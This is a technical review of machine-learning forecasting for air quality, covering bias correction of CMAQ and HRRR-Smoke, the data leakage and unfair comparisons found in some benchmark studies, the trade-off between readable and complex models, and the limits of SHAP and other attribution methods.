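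Dang and Halem (2024), in *Enhancing Air Quality Prediction through Bias Correction using Machine Learning on CMAQ*, split their data more cleanly, training on nine months and testing on September 2022. An LSTM cut the RMSE of ozone forecasts by 37 per cent, a U-Net by 38 per cent and a plain convolutional network by 41 per cent. They set out to compare the networks with a Kalman filter, but their abstract gives no score for the filter.

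All these percentages measure the gain over the uncorrected model, but a neural network should be compared with the Kalman correction NOAA already runs. Sleeman, Stajner and colleagues (2024), in *NOAA Operational Air Quality Forecasting Guidance*, report that a U-Net improved on the raw forecast and was "competitive with" the Kalman method, but they give no figures. If that means the two tie on average error, NOAA should keep the Kalman method, since staff can check it by hand. To justify replacing it, the network would have to show a clear gain on smoke days, which are the reason NOAA began the work. Neither abstract reports scores for those days separately.

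A network has the advantage that its developers can choose which errors it should avoid. Stergiou, Traka and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Method for Improving Community Multiscale Air Quality Forecast*, corrected CMAQ ozone at ten Texas stations with a network that combines convolutional and LSTM layers. Training on squared error gave balanced results, while an asymmetric version, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other, was best at detecting peaks. RMSE fell by 34 to 72 per cent, but an agency should probably expect smaller reductions, because the numerical inputs came from EQUATES, an archive of simulations of past years, and reconstructing past weather is easier than forecasting it.

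### Smoke in Alaska

HRRR-Smoke is a NOAA weather model that tracks smoke in cells 3 kilometres wide. In *Air Quality Nowcasting and Forecasting in Alaska Using Low-Cost Sensors and Satellites*, Mao, Bellamy and Wang found that it underestimated PM2.5 near the ground by up to a factor of five during fires, so a machine-learning correction sometimes had to make up for most of the pollution. Mao (2025) wrote that the correction was meant to "bypass the complexity of physics".

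Dong, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Reconstruct Historical Surface PM2.5 in Summer Alaska*, took eleven variables from the model, including smoke near the ground, smoke in the whole column of air, wind, temperature and rain. They matched them with PurpleAir monitors, cheap sensors that households and schools can install, of which Alaska had about 120 in 2022. These sensors need a correction of their own:

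PM2.5 = 0.524 × sensor reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75

A raw reading of 100 at 50 per cent humidity becomes 54. The target values that the network learned from are therefore the output of a regression, and an error in that regression would pass into every forecast.

A small convolutional network and a random forest both improved on HRRR-Smoke, and the network trained much faster. Mao and colleagues report that the correction cut the bias to 20 per cent in July 2022. That figure may understate the bias, because Dong and colleagues list the summers of 2021 and 2022 as the period for both training and testing. On separate data from June and July 2019 and from late July and early August 2023, the network still beat HRRR-Smoke, though some of its forecasts were too high and others too low.

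The correction also pointed to a fault in the physics. Its two most important inputs were smoke near the ground and smoke in the whole column. When HRRR-Smoke had little smoke near the ground but the sensors read high, it usually had plenty higher up. Dong and colleagues concluded that the model puts smoke at the wrong height and that their network moves some of it down. The input ranking alone would be weak evidence, but Mao and colleagues also compared temperatures on a smoky day. Measurements showed a strong layer of warm air over cold air that was missing from the model. Smoke strengthens this layer by absorbing sunlight, which warms the air around it and cools the ground below, and the layer keeps the smoke down.

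Mao and colleagues say the model fails to represent this feedback, but Yang (2026), in *Update on NOAA Atmospheric Composition and Air Quality Modeling*, says HRRR-Smoke does include the effect of smoke on radiation. Both can be right if the model includes the feedback but places the smoke too high or makes the feedback too weak to form the lid. Developers could test this by moving the smoke down and rerunning the model.

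This kind of correction cannot remove some of the error. HRRR-Smoke estimates emissions from the heat that satellites detect, and thick smoke or cloud can hide a fire. If HRRR-Smoke has no smoke anywhere, the network has none to move. Dong and colleagues filled some of these gaps with satellite measurements of aerosol optical depth, which improved the results further.

### What an auditor can check when a network makes the correction

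If the numerical model forecasts 30 µg/m³ and the network raises it to 36, an agency that saves both figures can explain the 30 through weather, emissions and chemistry, which leaves only the correction of 6 µg/m³ unexplained. Staff can compare that correction with what a Kalman filter would have added, set a limit above which a forecaster has to review it, and check each month whether corrections of that size improved the forecast.

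The Alaskan numbers show how this can fail. If HRRR-Smoke forecasts 10 µg/m³ and the network raises it to 40, three quarters of the published figure comes from the network, on the kind of day when people ask for reasons. The numerical model still supplies the network's inputs, so staff can say that it forecast thick smoke overhead, but they cannot show why that smoke should add 30 µg/m³ and not 15.

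A correction can also break relationships that the numerical model preserves. If separate networks adjust ozone and nitrogen dioxide, the corrected values may be a combination that the chemistry would not produce. And because the correction reflects errors under past emissions, an agency that uses the numerical model to simulate halving traffic has no good reason to apply it to the result.

### A network with the wind built in

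The Stockholm model forecasts PM10 up to three days ahead at nine stations. Zhang and Ma work at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, and Schlesinger works at SLB-analys, the city's air-quality analysts. They start from the standard equation for pollution in moving air:

∂c/∂t + u·∇c = ∇·(K∇c) + R + S

The concentration of a pollutant at a place changes as wind carries the pollutant in or out, turbulence mixes it, reactions and deposition alter it, and sources add more. Zhang and colleagues assign transport by wind to one part of the neural network and the other processes to another, reasoning that mixing, chemistry and emissions act locally while wind links one station to the next.

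The transport part gives each other station a score for every 12-hour block of the forecast. Alignment is 1 if the wind blows straight from that station to the target, 0 if it blows across and −1 if it blows the opposite way. Leaving out a small margin that the alignment must exceed, the score is:

score = a × wind speed × alignment − b × (distance / scale)² + fixed link

Training sets a, b, the scale and the fixed link, which allows for permanent features such as a ridge between two stations. The model drops stations that are not upwind and turns the remaining scores into shares that add up to 1:

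share = e^score / (sum of e^score over all upwind stations)

In an invented example, a = 0.5, b = 1, the scale is 2 km and there are no fixed links. Station A lies 2 km directly upwind, and station B lies 1 km away with an alignment of 0.5. In a wind of 4 metres per second, A scores 2 − 1 = 1 and B scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so A's share is 56 per cent and B's is 44 per cent. At 8 metres per second, the scores are 3 and 1.75, and A's share rises to 78 per cent. The printed formula multiplies a downwind station's score by zero, but e⁰ is 1, so the station would still get a share. According to the text, such stations get nothing, so the code presumably removes them first, but an auditor should check this.

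The local part uses attention, the weighting method found in transformers. It cuts each input at the target station into 12-hour blocks: past PM10, weather forecasts, calendar information and a pollution forecast from a numerical modelling system. For each future block it gives every input block a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the lists of numbers that represent the blocks:

local term = Σ (weight × block's numbers)

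The transport part then takes the local terms of the upwind stations, averages them using the shares, and adds the result to the target's own local term:

combined = local term + γ × transported term

Each station has its own γ, which sets how much transport matters there. A final layer converts the combined numbers into hourly PM10 through a nonlinear function. The model adds the two parts before this step, as numbers without units, so staff cannot split a forecast of 48 µg/m³ into amounts from the wind and from local streets, as they could with an additive model.

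### Its errors, its rivals and the missing ablations

Zhang and colleagues used hourly data from July 2020 to October 2024. They trained on the first 70 per cent, chose settings using the next 20 per cent and tested on the last 10 per cent. The results below are averages of the tests at 24, 48 and 72 hours, with the published mean squared errors converted to RMSE.

| Model | MAE (µg/m³) | RMSE (µg/m³) |
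|---|---|---|
| Stockholm model | 4.97 | 9.2 |
| Airformer | 5.48 | 9.9 |
| AirPhyNet | 5.55 | 9.9 |
| iTransformer | 5.55 | 10.3 |
| Crossformer | 5.80 | 10.0 |
| Transformer | 5.86 | 9.8 |

The Stockholm model had the lowest error at every range, with an MAE about 9 per cent below Airformer's, so its structure did not reduce its accuracy. But adding physics does not by itself lower the error. AirPhyNet, a network that solves equations for wind transport and mixing, did no better than Airformer, a transformer without those equations.

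The table compares the model only with five other neural networks. It omits persistence, regression and tree-ensemble forecasts, as well as the numerical forecast that the model receives as an input, so it does not show how much the network adds to what the city already had. The test also covers only the last tenth of the data, roughly June to October 2024. It therefore probably missed early spring, when road dust in Stockholm is usually worst because studded winter tyres grind dry streets.

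Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to the physics-guided design, but they report no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a model and measure the change in error. Removing the transport part might raise the error to Airformer's level or hardly change it. The improvement could also come from the local part or the choice of settings.

### Whether attention weights explain a forecast

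As evidence that their model is interpretable, Zhang and colleagues examined one 72-hour forecast for S:t Eriksgatan, a street in central Stockholm. When the wind was south-easterly, the transport shares went to two stations on that side of the city. When it turned south-westerly, a station called Lilla Essingen received 92 per cent in one block and 83 per cent in another. They conclude that the model learned a physically meaningful picture of transport, but the shares would have followed the wind whatever it had learned, because the model removes every station that is not upwind. The 92 per cent is also Lilla Essingen's share of the transported term, not of the PM10 on S:t Eriksgatan, and the shares always add up to 1, even when the wind brings almost no PM10.

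The local attention weights are harder to interpret. In this forecast the largest went to past PM10, air pressure and rain, which is plausible, but the model multiplies each weight by other values, so the weight alone does not show how much an input contributed. As a simplified example, suppose each block is represented by one number. If pressure has a weight of 0.7 and a number of 1, it contributes 0.7 to the sum. If past PM10 has a weight of 0.3 and a number of 20, it contributes 6, yet a chart of the weights would show pressure as the main reason. Attention weights are also never negative, so a forecaster cannot tell from a large weight on rain whether rain raised or lowered the forecast.

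In the Stockholm design, each weight applies to a block of data from one input over one 12-hour period, so staff can tell what it refers to. In a deep transformer, each layer mixes the inputs again, so by the last layer a weight no longer refers to any one of them. The Stockholm weights are a reasonable guide to where to look first. To find out whether a block mattered, staff can replace it with typical values, run the model again and see how much the PM10 forecast changes.

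## Whether readable models forecast less accurately

The Stockholm network, whose structure staff can partly follow, forecast better than five other networks. Most agencies face a simpler choice between a regression or additive model they can read and a tree ensemble or neural network they can't. They need to know how many correct warnings they would lose by using the readable model.

Rudin thinks that using a readable model usually doesn't reduce accuracy, a claim she and her colleagues repeat in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older, less favourable estimate by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of datasets. The lost predictive power matters a great deal to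 an agency if it affects forecasts for smoky days, and a general collection of datasets can't show whether it does.

### Prophet's easy win in Beijing

One air-quality study appears to settle the matter in favour of readable models. Gondal and colleagues took hourly figures for Beijing from December 2020 to June 2025 and trained five models to forecast PM2.5 and PM10 over the final week, or 168 hours. Two were the additive models Prophet and NeuralProphet. SARIMAX, a classical statistical method, adds up recent values, recent forecast errors, the same terms from 24 hours earlier and outside inputs. The less readable pair were an LSTM with one layer of 64 units and LightGBM with up to 500 trees. The PM2.5 results, with RMSE in µg/m³, were:

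| Model | Training RMSE | Validation RMSE | Test RMSE | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 24.6 | not reported | 5.4 | 0.94 |
| NeuralProphet | 52.0 | 41.9 | 17.8 | 0.38 |
| SARIMAX | 6.9 | 31.1 | 18.0 | 0.41 |
| LightGBM | 21.4 | 31.7 | 38.0 | −1.63 |
| LSTM | 49.7 | 49.6 | 40.0 | −2.49 |

The LSTM's R² of −2.49 means its squared errors were about three and a half times those from forecasting the week's average for every hour. On PM10, Prophet scored 0.96, while LightGBM scored −37.30 and missed by 144 µg/m³ on average. Gondal and colleagues conclude that additive models remain competitive with complex ones.

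### What Prophet knew about the week it forecast

The PM2.5 models used PM10 as an input and the PM10 models used PM2.5. Both also used nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and sulphur dioxide. Prophet needs a value for each input at every hour it forecasts. According to Prophet's documentation page *Modeling Holidays and Special Events*, forecasting an input first will probably not help unless it is easier to forecast than the target, because its errors carry over. PM10 includes PM2.5 and is hardly easier to forecast, and in this study forecasting each one first required a value for the other.

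Gondal and colleagues do not say where the test week's inputs came from, and describe no separate forecasts of them. If they used the recorded values, the test had data leakage, because no forecaster would have had those values at the start of the week. They call their method "leakage-safe" because they scaled the inputs using averages and spreads from the training period alone, which prevents a different kind of leak.

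Prophet's high score also suggests leakage. The final model had no weather inputs, and standard Prophet has no term for recent pollution. Without the five pollutants as inputs, the model had only a trend, a weekly curve and a yearly curve, which can't predict whether a particular Friday in June will be smoggy. An R² of 0.94 is implausible for a week-long forecast from those terms alone, but ordinary for an estimate of PM2.5 from PM10 in the same hour.

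Wang and Du (2026), in *Same-Hour Estimation and Multi-Horizon Forecasting of PM2.5 in Beijing*, compared the two tasks using hourly readings from 12 Beijing stations between March 2013 and February 2017. With the other pollutants' readings from the same hour as inputs, XGBoost, a boosted-tree program similar to LightGBM, reached an R² of 0.977. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, their best model reached 0.242. Removing PM10 from a regression raised its same-hour RMSE from 16.9 to 20.1 µg/m³, but raised the error of a one-hour forecast only from 20.1 to 20.3. The two studies cover different years and kinds of data, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, it would be surprising if Prophet could forecast a whole week so much more accurately than any of Wang and Du's models could forecast a day.

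A same-hour estimate can't be used to warn people in advance, but it can help identify monitors that may be faulty. If a PM2.5 monitor reads 30 while the estimate from PM10 and gas readings is 90, someone should inspect the monitor.

### Other problems with the Beijing scores

Gondal and colleagues used pollution data from OpenWeather, a company that blends satellite observations, station readings and numerical models into estimates for any coordinates a user enters. Their test therefore measures how well each model reproduced another model's output, rather than direct station readings. OpenWeather may also derive its PM2.5 and PM10 values from shared calculations, which would make it easier to infer one from the other than it is in real air.

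The test week was also unusually easy. Models normally do worse on new data than on training data, but between training and testing Prophet's mean absolute error fell from 14.4 to 4.3 and its RMSE from 24.6 to 5.4. NeuralProphet's RMSE fell by about two thirds. The data end in June, so the week probably missed Beijing's winter haze. Prophet is also the only model without a validation score, which would have covered about five months. The data split is unclear too. Gondal and colleagues assign 80 per cent of the data to training, 10 per cent to validation and the last seven days to testing, which leaves about another five months with no stated role.

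The five models were probably not even scored on the same hours. R² compares the squared errors with the variance of the observations, so a reader can work backwards from the published figures:

variance = RMSE² / (1 − R²)

For the LSTM this gives 40² / 3.49, or 458. It gives 18² / 0.59, or 549, for both SARIMAX and LightGBM, and 511 for NeuralProphet. Models tested on the same observations must share one variance, and rounding in the published figures changes these results by less than ten. The LSTM and NeuralProphet need a run of past hours before their first forecast, so they may have skipped the start of the week, which would change the variance. The mismatch is far too small to explain the gap between an RMSE of 5.4 and one of 40, but it means the models weren't all ranked on the same observations.

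The two complex models seem to have failed because of how the researchers set them up. The LSTM's mean absolute error, 38.8, is almost equal to its RMSE, 40, which happens only when nearly every miss is about the same size. If the misses also had the same sign, the network followed the week's ups and downs but its forecasts were consistently about 39 µg/m³ too high or too low. Correcting that constant error would cut its RMSE to √(40² − 38.8²), or about 10, well below those of NeuralProphet and SARIMAX. The LSTM's RMSE on its training data was twice Prophet's. This is evidence against Gondal and colleagues' claim that the LSTM tended to overfit, because an overfitted model learns the noise in its training data and so does well on it.

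LightGBM did overfit, by the same figures, but XGBoost was the best of Wang and Du's models at same-hour estimation, so LightGBM should have done far better if it had the same information as Prophet. An agency can't tell from this study which of the five models would forecast best in real use.

### Regressions and trees at the same lead time

Wang and Du's forecasts are a fairer test because they used only data available when each forecast was issued. They trained the models on the first 70 per cent of the period, checked the models' margins of error on the next 15 per cent, and tested on the last 15 per cent. All 12 stations' readings for a given hour went into the same part, so a model couldn't learn about the air at one station during a test hour from another station's readings. The averages over the past 6 and 24 hours excluded the hour being forecast.

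Two of the models were regressions with a penalty on large coefficients. For coefficients b and forecasts f of observations o, ridge regression minimises:

Σ (f − o)² + λ × Σ b²

The lasso uses absolute sizes instead of squares:

Σ (f − o)² + λ × Σ |b|

The penalty helps with inputs that rise and fall together. In the earlier example of calm wind and shallow mixing, a plain regression could give both terms a coefficient of 7, or give one 20 and the other −6. Ridge penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 98 in the first case and 436 in the second, so it favors the first. The lasso tends to drop one of the two inputs, which shortens the equation. Wang and Du searched among mixtures of the two penalties, called Elastic Net, and the pure lasso performed best at every lead time.

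The third model was an average of five versions of XGBoost, with between 69 and 137 trees. The table gives the RMSE of each model and of a persistence forecast, in µg/m³.

| Lead time | Persistence | Ridge | Lasso | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour (estimate) | 22.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| 1 hour | 21.4 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 20.7 |
| 6 hours | 61.3 | 55.8 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 24 hours | 98.2 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.7 |

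XGBoost had a large advantage only in the same-hour estimate, where its RMSE was 17 per cent below ridge's. In the real forecasts, XGBoost and the better regression had RMSEs within 3 per cent of each other, and the regression was more accurate at 1 and 24 hours. Wang and Du give margins of error for the models' RMSE and for their gains over persistence, but not for the gap between XGBoost and the regressions, so it's unclear whether XGBoost's small lead at six hours would hold in another test period.

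The comparison depends on the error measure. XGBoost had the lowest mean absolute error at all three lead times, 7 per cent below the regressions at six hours. Since RMSE gives more weight to large errors, XGBoost was probably better in ordinary hours and worse in some of the most polluted ones.

These regressions are also less readable than the Salt Lake City equation. Each began with 82 inputs, many of them versions of the same PM2.5 record at different time lags. An auditor can reproduce any forecast exactly, but a forecaster would struggle to explain in a sentence why a forecast is high.

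The main gap in the comparison is that Wang and Du gave the models only the weather at the time of issue, whereas an agency would also have a forecast of tomorrow's wind and temperature. Adding that forecast could help every model at 24 hours, and it might help trees more, since the effect of wind on pollution depends on the season and the temperature.

### One test year or 47 test months

A model that wins on one stretch of data can lose on others. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, forecast daily PM10 one to seven days ahead at a station in Elche, in south-eastern Spain. They scored each model by its improvement on persistence:

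skill = 1 − (model's RMSE / persistence's RMSE)

If persistence has an RMSE of 10, a model with a skill of 0.2 has an RMSE of 8, and a model with a skill of −0.2 has an RMSE of 12.

Researchers first trained XGBoost on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 2023, when its skill was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every lead time. They then imitated how an agency would run the model. Starting with data from 2017 to 2019, they forecast the next month, added that month to the training data, retrained, and continued to the end of 2023. Over 47 such months, XGBoost's average skill for next-day forecasts was −0.19. It failed to beat persistence at that lead time in 34 of the 47 months, and it was clearly better only from the fifth day on.

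SARIMA, which is SARIMAX without the outside inputs, went through the same monthly test. Its equation had five coefficients, for the last two days' readings, the last two forecast errors and an error from a week earlier. SARIMA's skill rose from 0.03 one day ahead to 0.20 six days ahead, and it beat XGBoost at all seven lead times.

The monthly test put XGBoost at a disadvantage partly because it began with little data. The station had readings for only about half the days in 2017, and a tree ensemble generally needs more examples than an equation with five coefficients. An agency with ten years of good records might see a different result. García Crespi and colleagues did not run a one-year test of SARIMA, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten XGBoost on 2023 alone. They tested only one station, where PM10 exceeded the European daily limit on about nine of the 344 days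 with data in 2023.

At that station the readable model was at least as accurate as the complex one, and it improved on persistence by 3 per cent for next-day forecasts. An agency could reasonably ask whether either model was worth installing for that purpose.

### Neural networks compared with each other

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AirQualityBench*, ran the largest of these comparisons. They collected hourly readings of six pollutants from 3,720 stations worldwide, trained 12 neural networks on data from 2021 to 2023, chose settings using 2024 data and tested on 2025 data. Many studies first fill gaps in the data with estimates, but they left the gaps in because about 41 per cent of readings were missing and an agency would have to forecast despite that.

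Larger networks were not consistently more accurate. For PM2.5 six hours ahead, the smallest network, with about 40,000 parameters, had a mean absolute error of 3.1 µg/m³, compared with 4.8 for the largest, which had 56 million. The most accurate, D2STGNN, had an error of 2.8 with 430,000 parameters but needed more than 16 gigabytes of memory. At 24 hours, the most accurate network was GWN, which used about a fourteenth as much memory as D2STGNN.

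The treatment of missing readings mattered about as much as the design of the network. When Xu and colleagues stopped giving D2STGNN information on which readings were missing, its overall error for forecasts 12 hours ahead rose from 6.62 to 7.45, and it dropped from second place to fifth. These errors combine pollutants measured in different units, so they can be used to rank models but can't be read as concentrations.

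AirQualityBench can't show how much accuracy an agency would lose by using a readable model, because its tables include no persistence forecast, regression or tree ensemble. An agency could use it to choose a network, but not to decide whether it needs one. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), a study of PM2.5 during California wildfires, is better designed in this respect because it scores persistence separately. Its trained networks start from the last reading and predict only the change over the next 6, 12 or 24 hours, so the persistence score shows how much of their accuracy comes from learning and how much from air quality changing slowly.

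A high score can mislead without that baseline. In *Shift-Aware Transfer Learning with Adaptive Dual-Encoder Fusion for PM2.5 Forecasting*, Band and Mohammadi (2026) trained LSTMs to forecast PM2.5 one hour ahead at 77 stations in Taiwan. A plain LSTM reached an R² of 0.872. A more elaborate design, which added a second network trained on American data, reached 0.873 and scored slightly higher without the American part. These scores are far above the −2.49 in the study by Gondal and colleagues, but that study forecast a week ahead, which is much harder. Persistence alone scored 0.947 one hour ahead in Wang and Du's Beijing data. PM2.5 in Taiwan may be harder to forecast, but Band and Mohammadi report no persistence score, so a reader can't tell whether either LSTM did better than repeating the last reading.

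### Evidence from schools and housing

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable and complex models on two tasks that public agencies face outside air quality. One was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for $645,000 or more, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect. For both tasks, the paper assumed that the agency could act on only a quarter of the pupils or houses.

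| Task and measure | Best readable model | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, share of all predictions correct | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Pupils, precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, share of all predictions correct | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Houses, precision in the top quarter | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Precision in the top quarter is the share of correct predictions among the 25 per cent of cases that a model ranks highest, or one minus the false alarm ratio. The readable models lost almost no overall accuracy, but the complex model led by seven percentage points on precision in the top quarter, which matched the assessors' work more closely. If assessors inspected a quarter of the 21,613 houses in the data, using the complex model would send about 380 more of their 5,400 visits to the right houses.

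The seven-point gap is specific to XGBoost. A random forest, which is just as hard to read, scored 0.78, the same as a single decision tree. The pupil data also had leakage, because the counts of absences and past failures included the year the models were predicting. Leakage can make a task so easy that the differences between models shrink, so the tie on the pupil data is weaker evidence than the gap on the housing data. Bell and colleagues consider the leakage harmless because it helped both kinds of model.

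They also tested whether people understand readable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property rental, showed them the models, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important input. On average the participants did no better with the readable models than with the complex ones. Many who saw a decision tree named the question at the top as the most important input even when it wasn't. Forecasters who use the same equation every morning would probably do better than people who saw a model for a few minutes, but an agency that gives up accuracy for readability should still check that its staff understand the model.

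Results also depend on which readable model an agency tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, as in air-quality forecasting, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, consistently did best. The paper tested no complex models, so it doesn't show whether readable models are less accurate than complex ones. It cites a study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against such a trade-off for modern additive models. Neither Wang and Du nor García Crespi and colleagues tried an explainable boosting machine, the obvious readable model to compare with XGBoost.

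### When the lower error belongs to the worse warning

The housing result has a parallel in Beijing. Wang and Du scored their models separately on the hours when PM2.5 reached 242 µg/m³ or more, about 4,000 station readings in the test period. The RMSE in µg/m³ was:

| Lead time | Persistence | Ridge | Lasso | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44.4 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 51.3 |
| 6 hours | 130.4 | 139.5 | 138.9 | 139.1 |
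| 24 hours | 184.8 | 226.8 | 218.3 | 230.9 |

In these hours, XGBoost lost its advantage at 6 hours ahead, and persistence beat all three trained models at 6 and 24 hours ahead. Trained models tend to pull forecasts towards the average, whereas persistence repeats a high reading unchanged.

This table doesn't justify an agency switching to persistence. It covers only hours that turned out to be heavily polluted, so methods that forecast high values score well and their false alarms aren't counted. By the variance formula used earlier, always forecasting the average of those hours would give an RMSE of about 91 in them, half that of persistence at 24 hours, but would also mean warning of heavy smog every day of the year. Wang and Du say that public warnings need a separate test of event detection and false alarms.

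An agency that chooses a forecasting model by its average error can choose the wrong one. Suppose PM2.5 is 20 µg/m³ on eight days and 80 on two, and the agency issues an alert when it forecasts 50 or more.

| | Eight clean days | Two episode days | MAE | RMSE | Episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 20 | 80 | | | |
| Model A | 20 | 45 | 7.0 | 15.7 | 0 of 2 |
| Model B | 38 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 2 of 2 |

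Model A is exact on the eight clean days and 35 too low on the other two. Its squared errors add up to 2 × 35², or 2,450, which gives an RMSE of √245, or 15.7. Model B is 18 too high on the clean days and 10 too low on the other two, so its squared errors add up to 8 × 18² + 2 × 10², or 2,792, and its RMSE is 16.7. Neither model produces a false alarm. Model A has the lower error on both average measures, by a wide margin on mean absolute error, but its forecasts trigger no warnings.

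If A were the complex model and B the readable one, a study that reported only average error would find the readable model less accurate, while an agency that counted warnings would find it better. If A were the readable model instead, the same study would not show that it performed worse on warnings.

Model A could still be useful. It forecasts higher values for every polluted day than for any clean day, so the agency could catch both episodes by issuing an alert whenever A forecasts more than 40. The agency would have to choose that trigger from earlier records and explain to the public why a forecast of 45 sets off an alert meant for 50. If A's forecasts for clean and polluted days overlapped, no trigger could catch every episode without false alarms.

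A fair comparison sets each model's trigger on past data so that both raise the same number of false alarms, then compares their hit rates. Bell and colleagues similarly fixed the number of inspections at a quarter of the houses, and that was the measure on which the complex model did better.

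## Whether feature attributions describe what a model does

Even when a complex model performs best in a fair test of warnings, the agency still has to explain the forecasts. Agency staff can compute feature attributions, usually with SHAP, and tell the public which input raised a forecast most. Suppose that input is the last PM10 reading, and a spokesperson says PM10 is the main reason for tomorrow's smog warning. Some listeners will think this describes the model, which forecast a high value because it received a high reading. Others will think it describes the air, where high PM10 today tends to come before high PM2.5 tomorrow. A city councillor may conclude that cutting PM10 today would prevent the smog.

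SHAP applies only to the statement about the model. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) applies the philosophy of science to explainable AI and treats whether an explanation fits a model and whether the model fits the world as separate questions. The councillor's reading and the emission cuts recommended from the Qingdao ranking both need still more evidence.

### Three models with the same forecasts

Suppose that at one station the last PM10 reading has always been 1.5 times the last PM2.5 reading. PM2.5 averages 40 µg/m³ and PM10 averages 60. Three developers each build a model to forecast PM2.5 for the next hour:

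Model A: forecast = PM2.5

Model B: forecast = PM10 / 1.5

Model C: forecast = ½ × PM2.5 + ⅓ × PM10

Today the readings are 80 and 120, so all three models forecast 80, which is 40 above the average. They also agree on every past day, so no accuracy test on those records can separate them. Their SHAP shares, each a coefficient times the input's distance from its average, are quite different:

| Model | Today's forecast | Share of PM2.5 | Share of PM10 | Forecast in a dust storm |
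|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 20 | 140 |

Every share correctly describes its model, but the shares contradict each other as explanations of the smog, and the records don't show which is right. The last column assumes that a dust storm raises PM10 to 300 while PM2.5 stays at 80. Model B then raises a false alarm, which staff could have foreseen from its attributions.

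Real readings are never perfectly correlated, but the correlation between PM10 and PM2.5 in the Qingdao data was 0.90. When two inputs are this closely correlated, small chance variations in the training data can determine which one a model uses.

### How SHAP fills in a missing input

SHAP's formula compares forecasts with and without each input, but most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in a value. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that this value comes from a baseline, which may be a single state, such as the average, or a sample of past days.

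The common method fills in a missing input without regard to the known ones. If PM2.5 is 80 and PM10 is missing, the software enters the average PM10 of 60. This combination is impossible because PM10 includes all the PM2.5. Model C returns 60 for it, which causes no problem because C is linear. A tree ensemble or neural network has not been trained on such combinations, so its output could be almost anything, and that output is used to calculate the shares.

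The software can instead fill in the missing reading from past days that resembled today. With PM2.5 at 80, it would enter a PM10 of 120, and every combination would be realistic. But each reading can then be inferred from the other, so whichever is added first raises the forecast from 40 to 80 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each reading is credited with 20 of the 40-point increase in all three models, including A, which ignores PM10.

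The common method suits an agency that wants to know whether a faulty PM10 sensor could spoil its forecasts, because it gives PM10 no credit in model A. The alternative is better for finding out which readings pointed to a smoggy day. Tree SHAP users may never face this choice, because the software by default uses the training data recorded in the trees. Staff can avoid much of the problem by adding the two shares together and reporting the total as "particles already in the air", which gets 40 in all three models under both methods. Higgs and colleagues similarly suggest that tests of explanations should change physically linked variables as a group.

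Attributions also depend on the baseline. Model A's PM2.5 share is 40 when compared with the yearly average of 40, but 10 when compared with a winter average of 70. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that predicted the global temperature for 2022 from a map of temperatures. The attributions highlighted the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was 0 °C, but land and the mid-latitude oceans when it was the average for 1850–1880. Both answers are defensible, so an agency should state which baseline it used, for example "an average winter day".

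### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real forecast, so researchers test attribution methods on artificial problems. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature. Each had 458 grid points, which varied together as they do in the real ocean. The quantity to predict, a stand-in for a regional climate, was a sum of separate curves:

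y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

x is the departure from the normal temperature at a point, and every curve C passes through zero, so the correct contribution of each point is the value of its curve. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 maps and tested it on the other 100,000, where its R² was just above 0.99. They then correlated the attributions from each method with the correct ones.

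Four methods, including occlusion, which sets an input to zero and records how the prediction changes, had an average correlation of about 0.8. The gradient had a correlation of almost zero. It measures how much a tiny change in an input would alter the prediction, not how much the input contributed to it. If a model adds 3 ppb of ozone for each extra degree, its gradient is +3 every day, but on a day 10 degrees colder than average the temperature lowers the forecast by 30 ppb. The Hong Kong display that Velumani and colleagues built likewise shows where a forecast is sensitive to the wind but not how much the wind contributed.

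Another method, which passes a prediction back through the network and counts only positive signals, did worse than the best four. In one example it gave the whole Atlantic a positive contribution when the correct contribution was negative. A forecaster using such a method could tell the public that rain had raised pollution when the rain had lowered it.

Mamalakis and colleagues did not test SHAP. It would probably also have scored about 0.8, since exact SHAP values equal the occlusion results for a sum of separate curves, one per input, with a zero baseline. Such a sum is an easy case for SHAP because no input changes the effect of another.

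The 0.8 is more worrying than it looks, because a network can predict almost perfectly and still divide the credit wrongly among its inputs. Occlusion measures exactly how the network's output changes when an input is set to zero, so most of the shortfall must come from differences between the curves the network learned and the true ones. Neighbouring points in the ocean vary together, so the network could shift credit between them with little loss of accuracy, just as models A and B do with PM2.5 and PM10. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which used a later benchmark of images of circular and square frames, notes that some mismatch will always remain because a trained network only approximates the true function.

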